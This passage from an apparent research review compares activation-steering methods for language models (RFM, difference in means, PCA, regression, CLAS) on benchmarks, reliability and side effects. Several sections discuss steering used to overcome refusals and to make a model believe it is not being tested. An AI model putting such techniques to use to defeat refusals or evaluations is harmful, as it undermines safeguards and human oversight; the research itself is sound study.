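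All five methods do best when the token is chosen by attention. Switching from the closing marker to that token raises the score of difference in means, the simplest method, by 32.3 points. Keeping the closing marker and replacing difference in means with the RFM adds 7.2 points, about 25 fewer.

Linear regression does slightly better than the RFM at "assistant", and logistic regression and difference in means do slightly better than it at the line break. All five methods do poorly at those two tokens, so I don't think their order there means much.

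PCA and difference in means never differ by more than 1.2 points in the table. PCA finds the direction along which the paired differences have the largest mean square, which equals the square of their mean plus their variance. If the prefix shifts nearly every activation the same way, the squared mean dominates and PCA returns almost the same direction as difference in means, so their scores are close.

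### Where the RFM's lead comes from

The scores by class, with the token chosen by attention, show that the RFM's lead over difference in means is uneven.

| Class | RFM | Difference in means | PCA | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.7% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 62.4% | 34.1% |
| Topophiles | 77.9% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 60.4% | 31.0% |
| Personas | 62.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 55.9% | 39.6% |
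| Experts | 78.6% | 61.0% | 56.9% | 71.8% | 52.7% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 96.5% |

On the experts class, the RFM scores 17.6 points higher than difference in means, well above the roughly five points that chance can add to a single class. Across the other four classes, the RFM, difference in means and PCA all average about 78%.

The RFM also helps with concepts other than experts. When Davarmanesh and colleagues averaged attention over the prompts instead of taking the maximum, every method's average fell, but the RFM's lead over difference in means grew to 6.8 points. Most of that lead came from personas (68.3% against 52.6%), topophiles (52.7% against 42.9%) and experts (74.9% against 66.3%). The RFM may be less affected when the chosen token suits a concept badly. At the line break, however, difference in means beats the RFM on experts by 43.7% to 33.9%.

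Linear regression's low score is harder to explain, since it uses the same labels and activations as the RFM. One likely cause is that it finds the direction that best predicts the label, which can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose a prefix adds 2 to an activation's first coordinate and 1 to its second. The first coordinate also varies a lot between prompts for unrelated reasons (variance 4), while the second varies little (variance 0.25), and these variations are independent. Difference in means finds (2, 1), or (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1. With plenty of data, linear regression weights each coordinate by its shift divided by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4), or (0.12, 0.99) when scaled to length 1. This direction relies mostly on the second coordinate because it predicts the label better, but steering along it barely changes the first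 coordinate, which the prefix changed most.

The range of coefficients may have made this worse. All five methods presumably used the same range, 0.55 to 0.8, which Davarmanesh and colleagues took from the original RFM study. In the example, the two directions have a dot product of about 0.55, so a push of 0.8 along the regression direction moves the activation only 0.44 along the other one. A method whose vectors need a stronger push would look worse than it is. The comparison would be fairer if each method had its own range, chosen by the same procedure.

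### How much of the gain the RFM explains

Soft labels raised linear regression's score from 50.8% to 83.5%, which is higher than the RFM's score with ordinary labels. With soft labels, the RFM reached 94.8%, still 11.3 points above linear regression.

This comparison is between the strongest of the five methods and the weakest, linear regression. Logistic regression could also use soft labels, and difference in means could easily do so by weighting each prefixed activation by its attention to the prefix before averaging. Until someone tests these closer competitors under the same conditions, the 11.3-point lead over linear regression shouldn't be taken as a lead over simple methods in general.

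The scores still allow a rough accounting. Going from difference in means at the closing marker to the RFM with both improvements raises the average from 42.1% to 94.8%, a gain of 52.7 points. Token choice contributes 32.3 of them. How the other 20.4 divide depends on the order of the remaining changes:

| Next steps after choosing the token | Gain from the RFM | Gain from the rest |
|---|---|---|
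| Switch to the RFM, then add soft labels | 3.8 points | 16.6 points |
| Switch to linear regression with soft labels, then to the RFM | 11.3 points | 9.1 points |

By this estimate, the RFM accounts for between 4 and 11 of the 53 points. Most of the improvement came from deciding which activations to use and how to label them. This estimate comes from one model and one benchmark, so the split could differ elsewhere.

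### Programs and human languages

The choice of method mattered much more in the February 2025 preprint's test of translation from Python to JavaScript. Beaglehole and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with vectors from each of the five methods. GPT-4o rated the RFM's translations highest overall. Linear and logistic regression also beat difference in means and PCA, and PCA produced no valid translations. The hand check of GPT-4o's top-rated programs showed that its ratings are a reasonable guide here.

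Regression beats difference in means on programs, but both kinds of regression do worse than difference in means on the 512 concepts when the token is chosen using attention. The training text may explain the reversal. The benchmark's prompts all end with the same few tokens, and the two halves of the data differ by a fixed prefix. The programming prompts end partway through a program, perhaps at a bracket or a variable name, so their activations probably vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the programming language.

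Such variation should hurt PCA most. Suppose the paired activations differ by 2 on average along the JavaScript direction, with a variance of 0.25, and by 0 on average along an unrelated direction, with a variance of 9. The average squared difference is 2² + 0.25 = 4.25 along the first and 9 along the second, so PCA picks the unrelated direction. Difference in means still finds the JavaScript direction, because the unrelated differences cancel out in the average. Regression goes further and discounts directions that vary a lot without predicting the label.

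Human languages gave a different result again. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings, out of 4, for translations of 100 English sentences:

| Model and language | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression | Difference in means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Mandarin | 3.92 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 3.94 | 3.91 |
| Llama, German | 3.76 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.76 | 3.79 |
| Llama, Spanish | 3.87 | 3.81 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 3.89 |
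| Gemma, Mandarin | 3.80 | 3.76 | 3.83 | 3.82 | 3.89 |
| Gemma, German | 3.92 | 3.89 | 3.93 | 3.94 | 3.86 |
| Gemma, Spanish | 3.93 | 3.82 | 3.92 | 3.93 | 3.85 |

PCA, which failed completely on programs, has the highest rating in three of the six rows. The RFM ties for the highest in one. The largest gap in any row is 0.13, which could easily be chance with 100 sentences. All the ratings are also so close to the maximum that this test can barely distinguish the methods.

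PCA succeeded here even though these training prompts also stopped partway through a text. This is consistent with the explanation for its failure on programs if the activations differ much more between English and another human language than between Python and JavaScript, because a large enough average difference would outweigh the unrelated variation. Measuring the average difference and the unrelated variation would be easy, and it would tell users in advance whether PCA is suitable for their data.

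The main reason to use the RFM is therefore its reliability. It came first on programs and on the benchmark with the best token, and it did about as well as the others on human languages. Each simpler method did badly on at least one of the tests or clearly trailed on part of one. Extracting directions with the RFM is also fast enough that computing time is rarely a reason to prefer a simpler method.

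### Two Newtons

In the Newton experiment, Beaglehole and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with vectors from PCA and linear regression. The model had given a mostly accurate account of the quarterback's career when steered with the RFM's vectors, but it invented people when steered with vectors from the other two methods.

When steered with PCA's Cam Newton vectors, the model described a basketball player, listed as a three-time champion with the Los Angeles Lakers in 2020 and then as a two-time champion in 2021. With the linear regression vectors, it credited Newton with the laws of motion and with inventing the first baseball in 1876. When asked whether Newton was born in America, the PCA-steered model placed Isaac Newton's birthplace, Woolsthorpe, in Massachusetts. The model steered with linear regression described a former football player called Dwayne "The Rock" Newton, born in Cincinnati.

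Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that PCA and linear regression learned less specific vectors. The answers fit that conclusion, since both methods moved the model toward American sport but not to the right athlete. But linear regression did nearly as well as the RFM in the opposite direction. When asked about Cam Newton's accomplishments and steered toward Isaac Newton, the model described an English polymath who wrote *Opticks* in 1704, which is true of Isaac.

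Some of the errors may not come from steering. Without steering, the same model listed Cam Newton as having played 15 seasons in the NFL, when he played 11. An 8-billion-parameter model hasn't learned every athlete's career well, and a vector can't supply facts that the model lacks.

The comparison also consists of only three questions and answers, which the researchers selected. It was fair in giving all three methods the same search over coefficients and blocks, but it includes too few answers to estimate a success rate. A larger test could ask 100 questions about each man, check the answers against the two Wikipedia articles, and repeat this with other shared names.

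The preprint also compares RFM with logistic regression for poetry, using a similar set of samples. RFM vectors turned advice about colds, job applications and groceries into verse or something close to it. Logistic regression is shown at three coefficients. At two of them, the answers remained ordinary prose lists. At the third, the model gave an empty answer about colds, clipped phrases about job applications and an ordinary shopping list. The samples suggest that logistic regression's vectors went from too weak to too strong with no useful range in between, but they again cover only three questions.

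### Who ran the comparisons

Radhakrishnan, who helped develop the RFM, is an author of both papers that supply these figures. Developers usually know how to get the best results from their own method, and the tuning in the February 2025 preprint was somewhat uneven. The researchers tried 30 combinations of settings for the RFM and 11 penalties for linear regression, but ran logistic regression at its software's default settings. However, researchers set on promoting the RFM could have left out the full table that Davarmanesh and colleagues published, in which difference in means comes within four points of the RFM.

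In a third comparison, which also has authors from the RFM group, Hsu and colleagues tested vectors from the RFM, logistic regression and difference in means on 11 tasks, such as writing C++ or avoiding repetition, in four models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Their evaluation is stricter than the benchmark's. For each task, they chose the settings on one set of prompts and scored the answers to 50 others, allowing up to 1,024 tokens per answer.

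Varying the steering strength with the text gave the best average for every extraction method in every model, and Hsu and colleagues credit the improvement to that change rather than the choice of vector. On several tasks, even random directions could steer a model this way, although vectors from probes generally worked better. Successful steering therefore may not mean that a direction represents the concept, at least when a second component has learned how to use that direction.

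### Steering against a prompt

None of this shows that steering works better than prompting. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) says that steering "can improve model capabilities beyond standard prompting". Davarmanesh and colleagues cite the study as evidence of better performance on technical tasks such as coding. The *Science* article, as quoted by UC San Diego, says only that understanding internal representations "could lead to" fundamental improvements in performance and safety.

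A gain over "standard prompting" means more if the prompt was carefully developed. Trying several coefficients and keeping the best answer gives steering several attempts, so a fair comparison gives the prompt the same number. If a prompt produces a correct program half the time, and the attempts are independent, six attempts will include at least one correct program 98% of the time. Steering with six coefficients could also reach 98% even if the vector had no effect. Choosing the coefficient on separate problems, as Hsu and colleagues do, removes this advantage.

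The translation tests don't show whether steering works better than prompting, because their prompts deliberately leave out the target language. They show that a vector can substitute for a missing instruction, but a user who wants JavaScript can ask for it in the prompt.

For the 512 concepts, the obvious prompt to compare with steering is the prefix used to produce the vectors. One could put "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." before each of the five test questions, try a few rewordings to match the number of coefficients, and have GPT-4o score the answers by the same rule. I expect a modern chat model to do well, because if the prefix had no effect on the model, its activations would contain little for the RFM to find.

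Steering could still outperform the prefix used to find its direction, because a coefficient can push the activations further than the instruction does, and soft labels give more weight to the prompts that the prefix influenced most. A yes-or-no score can't distinguish a better answer from one that is merely more exaggerated.

In the best-known independent comparison, *AxBench* (2025), prompting beat every steering method tested on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning came second, and difference in means and sparse autoencoders did much worse. The judge rated each answer on whether it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and a zero on any of these made the whole score zero. A steered answer that keeps mentioning the concept but doesn't address the question would therefore score zero, although it would pass on the 512-concept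 benchmark.

*AxBench* didn't include the RFM, and it added vectors at one block at a time, whereas RFM steering usually adds smaller vectors at nearly all of them. Its result therefore doesn't directly contradict the claim about capabilities, but it does put the burden of proof on those who favor steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, the RFM beat difference in means by only four points when both used the same token and labels, and a gain of that size probably wouldn't overcome a large deficit against prompting. If RFM steering does catch up with prompting on *AxBench*, I expect the number of blocks and the choice of training activations to matter more than the RFM itself.

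Hsu and colleagues offer some evidence that the gap can narrow. Their steering, whose strength varies with the text, matched or exceeded LoRA and ReFT, two fine-tuning methods of the kind that came second in *AxBench*. The comparison covers only small amounts of data and the smallest version of each fine-tuning method. All the methods learned from ten written answers per task, but steering also used between 50 and 200 labelled prompts, which the fine-tuning methods couldn't use. Such labels are easy to get, so users can benefit from this advantage, but it means the methods weren't compared on equal information. The comparison also didn't include an explicit instruction as a baseline, because the tasks were designed to leave it out of the prompt.

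Steering has its strongest claim to do something an ordinary prompt can't when it is used to overcome refusals. In the February 2025 preprint, Llama declined two harmful requests without steering and answered both with it, and Davarmanesh and colleagues describe jailbreaking as a behaviour that prompting can't readily induce. But a plain request is a weak baseline, and steering should be compared with prompts designed to get past refusals. Davarmanesh and colleagues cite several papers on searching for such prompts automatically, including one whose method takes about twenty queries. Steering needs only one set of vectors for many requests, which saves considerable work for anyone with access to the model's activations.

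## Does the same steering strength work on every input and throughout an answer?

A single control coefficient can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another, because their activations start at different projections on the concept vector. Suppose an answer expresses the concept once the projection reaches 2 and becomes incoherent once it passes 4. An activation that starts at −1 then needs a coefficient between 3 and 5, while one that starts at 1.5 needs a coefficient between 0.5 and 2.5. These ranges don't overlap, so no single coefficient works for both.

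Real models don't have such sharp limits, and the limits probably differ between prompts too. Steering can also make the concept less likely, in which case steering more strongly in the same direction is unlikely to help.

### Pushes that backfire

Early steering studies mostly reported averages, which hide such failures. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most were about a model's personality and opinions, and others covered flattery, truthfulness and risky traits such as a preference for immediate rewards. For each set, they extracted a vector by difference in means and added it at one block of Llama 2 7B or Qwen1.5 14B, scaled by multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured how the model's preference for the answer showing the trait changed as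 the multiplier rose.

For several traits, the preference moved the wrong way on almost half of the questions. The answer format was part of the cause. A model could be easier to steer toward the trait when the matching answer was labelled B rather than A, or was "Yes" rather than "No". The researchers had balanced the labels in the training data, so the vector itself shouldn't have favoured a letter. The favoured letter differed between traits, and for many traits most of the variation remained unexplained.

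The vectors also tended to work less well when the researchers added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the trait. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model toward things it doesn't normally do.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all questions, with rates from 3% to 50% for individual sets. This happened less often when the differences between activations with and without the trait pointed in similar directions. For example, an average difference of (1, 0) can come from many differences close to (1, 0), or from half at (3, 0) and half at (−1, 0). In the second case, the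 average points the wrong way for half of the inputs.

Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the trait were well separated along the vector. However, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that measures of separation didn't predict success across 50 behaviours, so a quick test of separation before steering may not reliably predict whether it will work.

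### Newer models and written answers

A shift in preference between two options may be too small to change the answer, so these figures don't directly measure failures in ordinary text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested written answers. Fan, Cheng and colleagues steered Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using vectors from difference in means and from a linear probe. They tried many strengths and generated 1.42 million answers. A judge model sorted these into answers that lacked the concept, answers that expressed it coherently, and answers that no longer addressed the prompt. Its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators.

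The success rate rose and then fell as the steering coefficient increased. Between 11% and 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. These rates include coefficients that were too weak or too strong, so they understate the success rate with a tuned coefficient. But no single coefficient worked well for all the concepts. Some concepts could be steered with a broad range of coefficients, while for others a small increase took the answers from unaffected to incoherent.

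The prompt also mattered, though less than the concept. This suggests that choosing a coefficient separately for each concept, as RFM users already do, solves a large part of the problem. Some prompts may still respond weakly. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its prompts barely responded at standard strengths. A multiplier of 8 affected nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

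These failures can occur even when the average effect is stable. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering coefficients for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested them unchanged on new questions. The average effects on the original and new questions had a rank correlation of 0.945. But an average gain of 10 percentage points can mean that two-thirds of the inputs gain 25 points and the rest lose 20. A company could accept that if it cared about overall tone, but not if it relied on steering to block every dangerous answer.

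Tan, Braun, Fan, Raj and their colleagues computed their steering vectors with difference in means or linear probes and added them at one block at a time. None of them tested RFM vectors, which people usually add at nearly every block.

### Letting the activation set the strength

The RFM group's reply to the problem is Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), which Hsu and colleagues introduced in April 2026. It still adds ε*c* to the activation *a* at each block, but it computes the coefficient from the activation:

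ε = *s*·*a* + *b*

Here *s* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and *b* is a constant. The researchers call the pair a sensing vector, and each block has its own.

In the opening example, setting *s* = −*c* and *b* = 3 would solve the problem. The activation at −1 would get a push of 4 and the one at 1.5 a push of 1.5, so both would end at 3. CLAS doesn't impose this rule. Its weights can respond to any direction in the activation, and the coefficient can become negative where a positive push would backfire.

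Training starts with every sensing vector at zero, so there is no steering at first. For each task, the researchers use ten prompts with written answers that carry out the task even though the prompts don't mention it. For example, a programming problem that names no language is paired with a solution in C++. Training adjusts *s* and *b* at every block to make each next token of these answers more probable, while the model's parameters and the concept vectors stay fixed. For Llama 3.1 8B, it adjusts 4,097 numbers at each of 32 blocks, or 131,104 in total. Training took a little over three minutes on average, compared with about 65 minutes to search for one fixed coefficient by generating and scoring answers.

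The 11 tasks included writing C++, avoiding repetition, doing step-by-step arithmetic, translating, writing positive film reviews, using elaborate vocabulary, refusing toxic requests and overcoming refusals. The table gives the average scores on new prompts for each extraction method.

| Vectors and strength | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, fixed | 51.3% | 65.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
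| RFM, CLAS | 58.9% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| Logistic regression, fixed | 55.1% | 66.3% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Logistic regression, CLAS | 58.9% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| Difference in means, fixed | 46.8% | 69.0% | 75.9% | 74.6% |
| Difference in means, CLAS | 58.6% | 82.2% | 77.5% | 87.2% |

With RFM vectors, CLAS scored 8 to 21 points higher than a fixed coefficient. RFM's advantage over the other two extraction methods on these tasks appeared only when the strength could vary. With a fixed coefficient, RFM had the lowest average of the three methods in every model except the smallest, but with CLAS it had the highest in three models and tied for the highest in the fourth.

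The gains differed greatly between tasks. Averaged over the four models, CLAS with RFM vectors raised the score for avoiding repetition from 58.5% to 93.8% and the score for step-by-step arithmetic from 42% to 76%. The score for positive reviews rose by only 1.5 points, and the score for elaborate vocabulary fell by almost five. A fixed coefficient seems adequate for a uniform change of style, but not for tasks that require different behaviour at different points in the answer. The benchmark of 512 moods, personas and similar concepts consists mostly of uniform style changes, so testing on it would probably miss much of the problem.

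### What explains the gain

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from adapting to the input. An earlier method, DSAS, also adapts to the input, using a logistic probe at each block to scale one common coefficient. With RFM vectors, it scored within three points of a fixed coefficient in every model. Hsu and colleagues point out that DSAS searches for only one overall scale, so it can't adjust for activation lengths that differ between blocks, and that its probes learn to detect when to steer but not how strongly. But CLAS differs from a fixed coefficient in more than its use of context, because its strength also varies between blocks and is learned from written answers. Comparing CLAS with a constant for each block, trained on the same answers, would show how much the context adds.

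The sensing vectors can also account for much of the performance. On Qwen2.5 7B, CLAS averaged 72.4% with a random direction at each block, higher than the RFM's vectors with a fixed coefficient. Random directions with a fixed coefficient scored only 32%.

On average, CLAS did better than the fine-tuning methods LoRA and ReFT in the three larger models, although its lead over LoRA in Llama 3.1 8B was less than a point. In Llama 3.2 1B, both fine-tuning methods did better than CLAS. These averages exclude the task of overcoming refusals, on which CLAS scored between 65% and 88% and neither LoRA nor ReFT exceeded 2% in any model.

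An appendix also gives scores for unsteered models whose prompts state the task. On the nine tasks that don't involve refusal, the instruction averaged 88.9% in Qwen2.5 7B and CLAS averaged 85.1%. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 56.8% and 55.2%. So CLAS nearly matches a plain instruction on these tasks, and its clear advantage is on the two refusal tasks.

The steering needed can also change direction within an answer. In one experiment, models had to fill three fields of a structured format: a negative version of a document, a positive version and an exact copy. A fixed coefficient pushes every field the same way. None of the 40 values tried on each model did well on both edited versions, and large values often broke the format. CLAS used the same RFM vectors and did well on both, while copying the document almost perfectly in the third field. It also succeeded when the fields called for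 simple and complex vocabulary, or for a wordy version and a summary.

### Returning to the question

Even if a coefficient suits the prompt, its effect may not last for the whole answer. Each new token depends on the text so far as well as on the steering, so a model can react to what it has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stops partway through a steered answer, writes that it made a mistake and returns to the question while the steering continues.

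They used 38 prompts that asked for an explanation, such as how to calculate a probability. They added an unrelated direction from a sparse autoencoder at one block for every token the model generated. They set the strength for each direction so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model scored each attempt, and counted a new one only where the text explicitly started over, with words such as "wait, that's not right".

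In one example, the researchers steered the model toward body positions. The model began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, although the second still included an irrelevant law of optics.

Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in about half of those cases, so it recovered in 3.8% of all answers. Four smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Gemma 2, recovered in less than 1%. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. The recoveries don't depend on sparse autoencoders, since the rate was 3.6% in 278 answers steered with vectors made from Wikipedia articles.

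Off-topic text in a model's answer can be enough to make it correct itself, even without steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue, it started over in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. Steering the model on the same prompts made corrections less frequent and less successful. It started over in only 2% to 3% of cases, and half of those corrections succeeded.

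The recovery after a correction is harder to explain. Under continued steering, the text after a restart averaged 54.5 points for relevance. When the researchers supplied an on-topic passage of the same length and let the steered model continue from there, the continuation averaged 30.4. Without a passage, it averaged 8.7. They conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for only about half of the recovery. The unexplained part may be smaller than this suggests, because they define a recovery as a restart that improved the answer. The 54.5 average therefore probably includes only successes, while the 30.4 average also includes continuations that went badly.

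The rates probably don't carry over directly to RFM steering. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering at several blocks or with probes, and they chose directions unrelated to the question. A boastful explanation of probability still answers the question, so the model has less to correct. Recovery would also be hard to see in the 512-concept benchmark, because answers of at most 20 words leave little room to start over. However, the strict definition of a restart understates recovery by excluding any gradual return to the topic.

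### Does steering get harder as models improve?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that if a model can recover from a weak push and becomes incoherent under a strong one, steering works only at strengths in between. The post argues that this range will narrow, and could eventually vanish, as models get better at understanding their own text. The author is especially concerned about steering used to make a model believe that it isn't being tested, because safety tests could come to depend on this kind of steering.

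The post offers some evidence for this, but not much. Besides the question about the caracara, the author tried to steer three smaller Gemma 3 models into naming the wrong city and the wrong planet, and again found a narrower range in larger models. The author suspects that larger models store well-known facts more redundantly, which would make it unusually hard to steer them into stating false ones. A model holds its guess that it is being tested less firmly than a textbook fact, so that guess might be easier to change.

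Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, also found that steering weakens as models get larger. They used difference in means, steering one block at a time, to change how often Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters chose to refuse. Their fitted curve for the peak effect falls from about 0.21 for the 7-billion model to 0.09 for the 13-billion model and 0.08 for the 70-billion model, so the effect levels off instead of vanishing. But the curve has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models, so it can't support predictions for other sizes. Steering one block also affects a smaller part of the computation in a model with 80 blocks than in one with 32, and steering at nearly every block may avoid that disadvantage.

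Beaglehole and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models are more steerable, but they steered at many blocks and mostly tested concepts that concern tone. The CLAS results seem to agree, since scores rise from the 1-billion- to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. However, larger models are better at arithmetic and translation even without steering, so part of that rise reflects ability rather than steerability.

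Llama 3.3 70B recovered from irrelevant topics most often, yet it also passed 86% of the benchmark's questions in its best run. Its recovery rate can't establish a trend with model size, because McKenzie and colleagues can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. There is little sign so far that steering toward moods and personas is about to fail. The post's warning applies more to false beliefs and long answers, where a model has something to correct and enough room to do so.

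Recovery may also become easier to trigger. When McKenzie and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track after going off-topic, it recovered in 14.8% of answers, compared with 3.8% without the instruction. Commenters on the post object that its author tested only the simplest kind of steering, and they recommend using more blocks and better vectors. The author accepts this but replies that safety would then depend on finding a better steering method each time models improve.

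## What else changes in a model's output when a concept is steered?

A steered answer can express the intended concept and still be worse than the model's unsteered answer. It may be repetitive or incoherent, contain a factual or calculation error, or change in other unintended ways. The model may also comply with a request it would normally refuse. Each of these side effects needs its own test, because a fluent answer can still be wrong or too long.

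### How one vector can cause all four

Loss of fluency depends mostly on the size of the push. During training, a model's later blocks learn to process the activations that ordinary text produces. Suppose the projections onto a concept vector normally lie between −2 and 2. A push of 1 leaves most activations within that range, but a push of 10 moves all of them outside it, giving the later blocks inputs they weren't trained to process. Repetition can also occur because steering favours the same words at every token. Once one of those words appears in the text, attention to it can make it even more likely to appear again.

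Steering can cause errors on unrelated tasks well before the text breaks down. If a model steered toward boasting multiplies 17 by 23, the same steering applies as it writes the digits. Suppose the right digit has a score of 5.0 and a wrong one has 4.5. If steering raises the wrong digit's score by 0.6 more than the right one's, it can change the answer without making the text less fluent. Even if steering has only a 1% chance of spoiling each step of a calculation, a 20-step calculation fails about 18% of the time.

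Steering one concept also changes others, partly because their directions overlap. If the vector for boasting has a dot product of 0.3 with a direction for long answers, steering with a control coefficient of 0.6 at 31 blocks could raise the projection onto that direction by about 5.6 in total, assuming both directions stay the same across blocks and each block passes the change on unaltered. Steering also strengthens any accidental features the vector picked up from its training prompts. It can weaken refusals in the same way, because a model's tendency to refuse also depends on its activations.

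### What the RFM studies measured

The tests on human languages in the February 2025 preprint give some evidence about side effects, because a good translation must preserve meaning. Beaglehole and colleagues report near-perfect ratings, which suggests that steering did little damage to the content. But the model was given each sentence and didn't need to recall any facts, and the ratings come from the best steering coefficient.

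The preprint's main text reports no fluency score for steered answers and no result on a general benchmark with the vectors added. Its seven benchmarks test detection, not steering. The sample answers, such as the false Newton biographies, aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

The 512-concept benchmark doesn't measure what else changes, because GPT-4o judges the steered model's short answers only on the concept. A model steered toward Ada Lovelace could pass every question even if steering had made it worse at arithmetic. A simple, direct test would be to give the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects, with and without the vector, at the coefficient that works for the concept. If accuracy were near 70%, each score would typically vary by about 1.5 points by chance, so a ten-point loss would be easy to see.

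### Quality against strength

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate how much a model favours a concept from how well it still does its task. For each question they take two written answers that differ in the concept, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They then compute the probabilities p₊ and p₋ that the model gives to the two answers, and combine them in two ways:

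preference = ln(p₊ / p₋)

utility = ln((p₊ + p₋) / (1 − p₊ − p₋))

The table uses invented probabilities, far higher than a model would give to any particular long answer, to show how the measures differ.

| Steering | Favourable review | Unfavourable review | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Moderate | 30% | 10% | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Too strong | 3% | 1% | 1.1 | −3.2 |

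In the last row, the model is still three times as likely to write the favourable review as the unfavourable one, but 96% of the time it writes neither. Its output could then be gibberish or a good review in different words. Utility falls in both cases, so it is a stricter measure than the quality of the answer.

Xu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B at one block each, with vectors for psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from *AxBench*. As the steering strength grew, preference first rose almost linearly, then curved and levelled off. Utility was generally highest near zero strength and declined gradually in both directions before levelling off too. LoRA and direct changes to the model's weights produced similar curves, so the trade-off isn't unique to steering.

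Their explanation is that ordinary activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole activation space. A straight push eventually leaves the surface, and the later blocks then process the activation less reliably. A factor D, between 0 and 1, represents this loss at steering strength m:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the push meets the surface, L sets how far it can go beyond that point before the decline becomes serious, and p sets how steep the decline is. All three can differ between positive and negative strengths. The two measures then follow the curves

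preference = (αm + β) × D(m) + b

utility = β′ × D(m) + b′

where α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the direction for the preference, and β, b, β′ and b′ are constants. The strength affects utility only through D, because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector hardly overlaps with any direction for doing the task well.

With α = 2, β′ = 3, L = 4, p = 1/2 and the other constants at zero, the curves give these values:

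| Strength m | D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 3.58 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 3.88 | 0.73 |

Raising the strength from 0 to 1 increases preference by 1.79 and lowers utility by 0.32. Raising it from 4 to 8 increases preference by only 0.30 and lowers utility by 0.61, but a judge that scores only the concept would still give strength 8 a higher score.

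The curves account for more than 95% of the variation in most of the experiments, but the preference curve has up to nine adjustable constants and the data are smooth, which makes a close fit easier to get. Xu and colleagues also ran a harder test, fitting the curves to one set of questions and applying them to another. With difference-in-means vectors, the preference curve for power-seeking in Gemma still explained 99% of the variation, but the one for psychopathy did worse than guessing the average. Xu and colleagues also infer D from the answers' probabilities without measuring how far the activations are from any surface. The formula therefore summarizes the trade-off well, but the fits don't confirm the explanation for it.

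Written answers show a similar trade-off. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, GPT-4.1 scored answers from Llama 3.1 8B from 0 to 100 on the steered trait, coherence and relevance. As the coefficient increased, the trait score rose, peaked and then fell, as the formula by Xu and colleagues also predicts when p is above 1/2. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest coefficients. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 when the same traits were prompted. The steered averages cover all the trials, probably including coefficients far above the useful ones, so a tuned coefficient should reduce coherence and relevance less.

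More training examples allowed stronger steering. For a vegan persona, vectors from larger datasets still worked at coefficients where those from smaller datasets failed, probably because a vector from few examples contains more noise. For example, if a noisy vector is (0.6, 0.8) and only the first coordinate represents the concept, moving an activation 3 units along the concept requires a coefficient of 5, which also moves it 4 units in an unrelated direction. A cleaner vector, (0.8, 0.6), requires a coefficient of only 3.75 and moves the activation 2.25 units in the unrelated direction. If RFM vectors are cleaner than those from simpler methods, they should do less damage at the same concept strength, but a score for the concept alone would not measure that difference.

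There is less evidence about how steering affects unrelated tasks. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* cites 2025 work by Soo and colleagues, who found that weak steering preserved a model's capabilities, but performance fell further as steering got stronger.

### Traits that move along with the target

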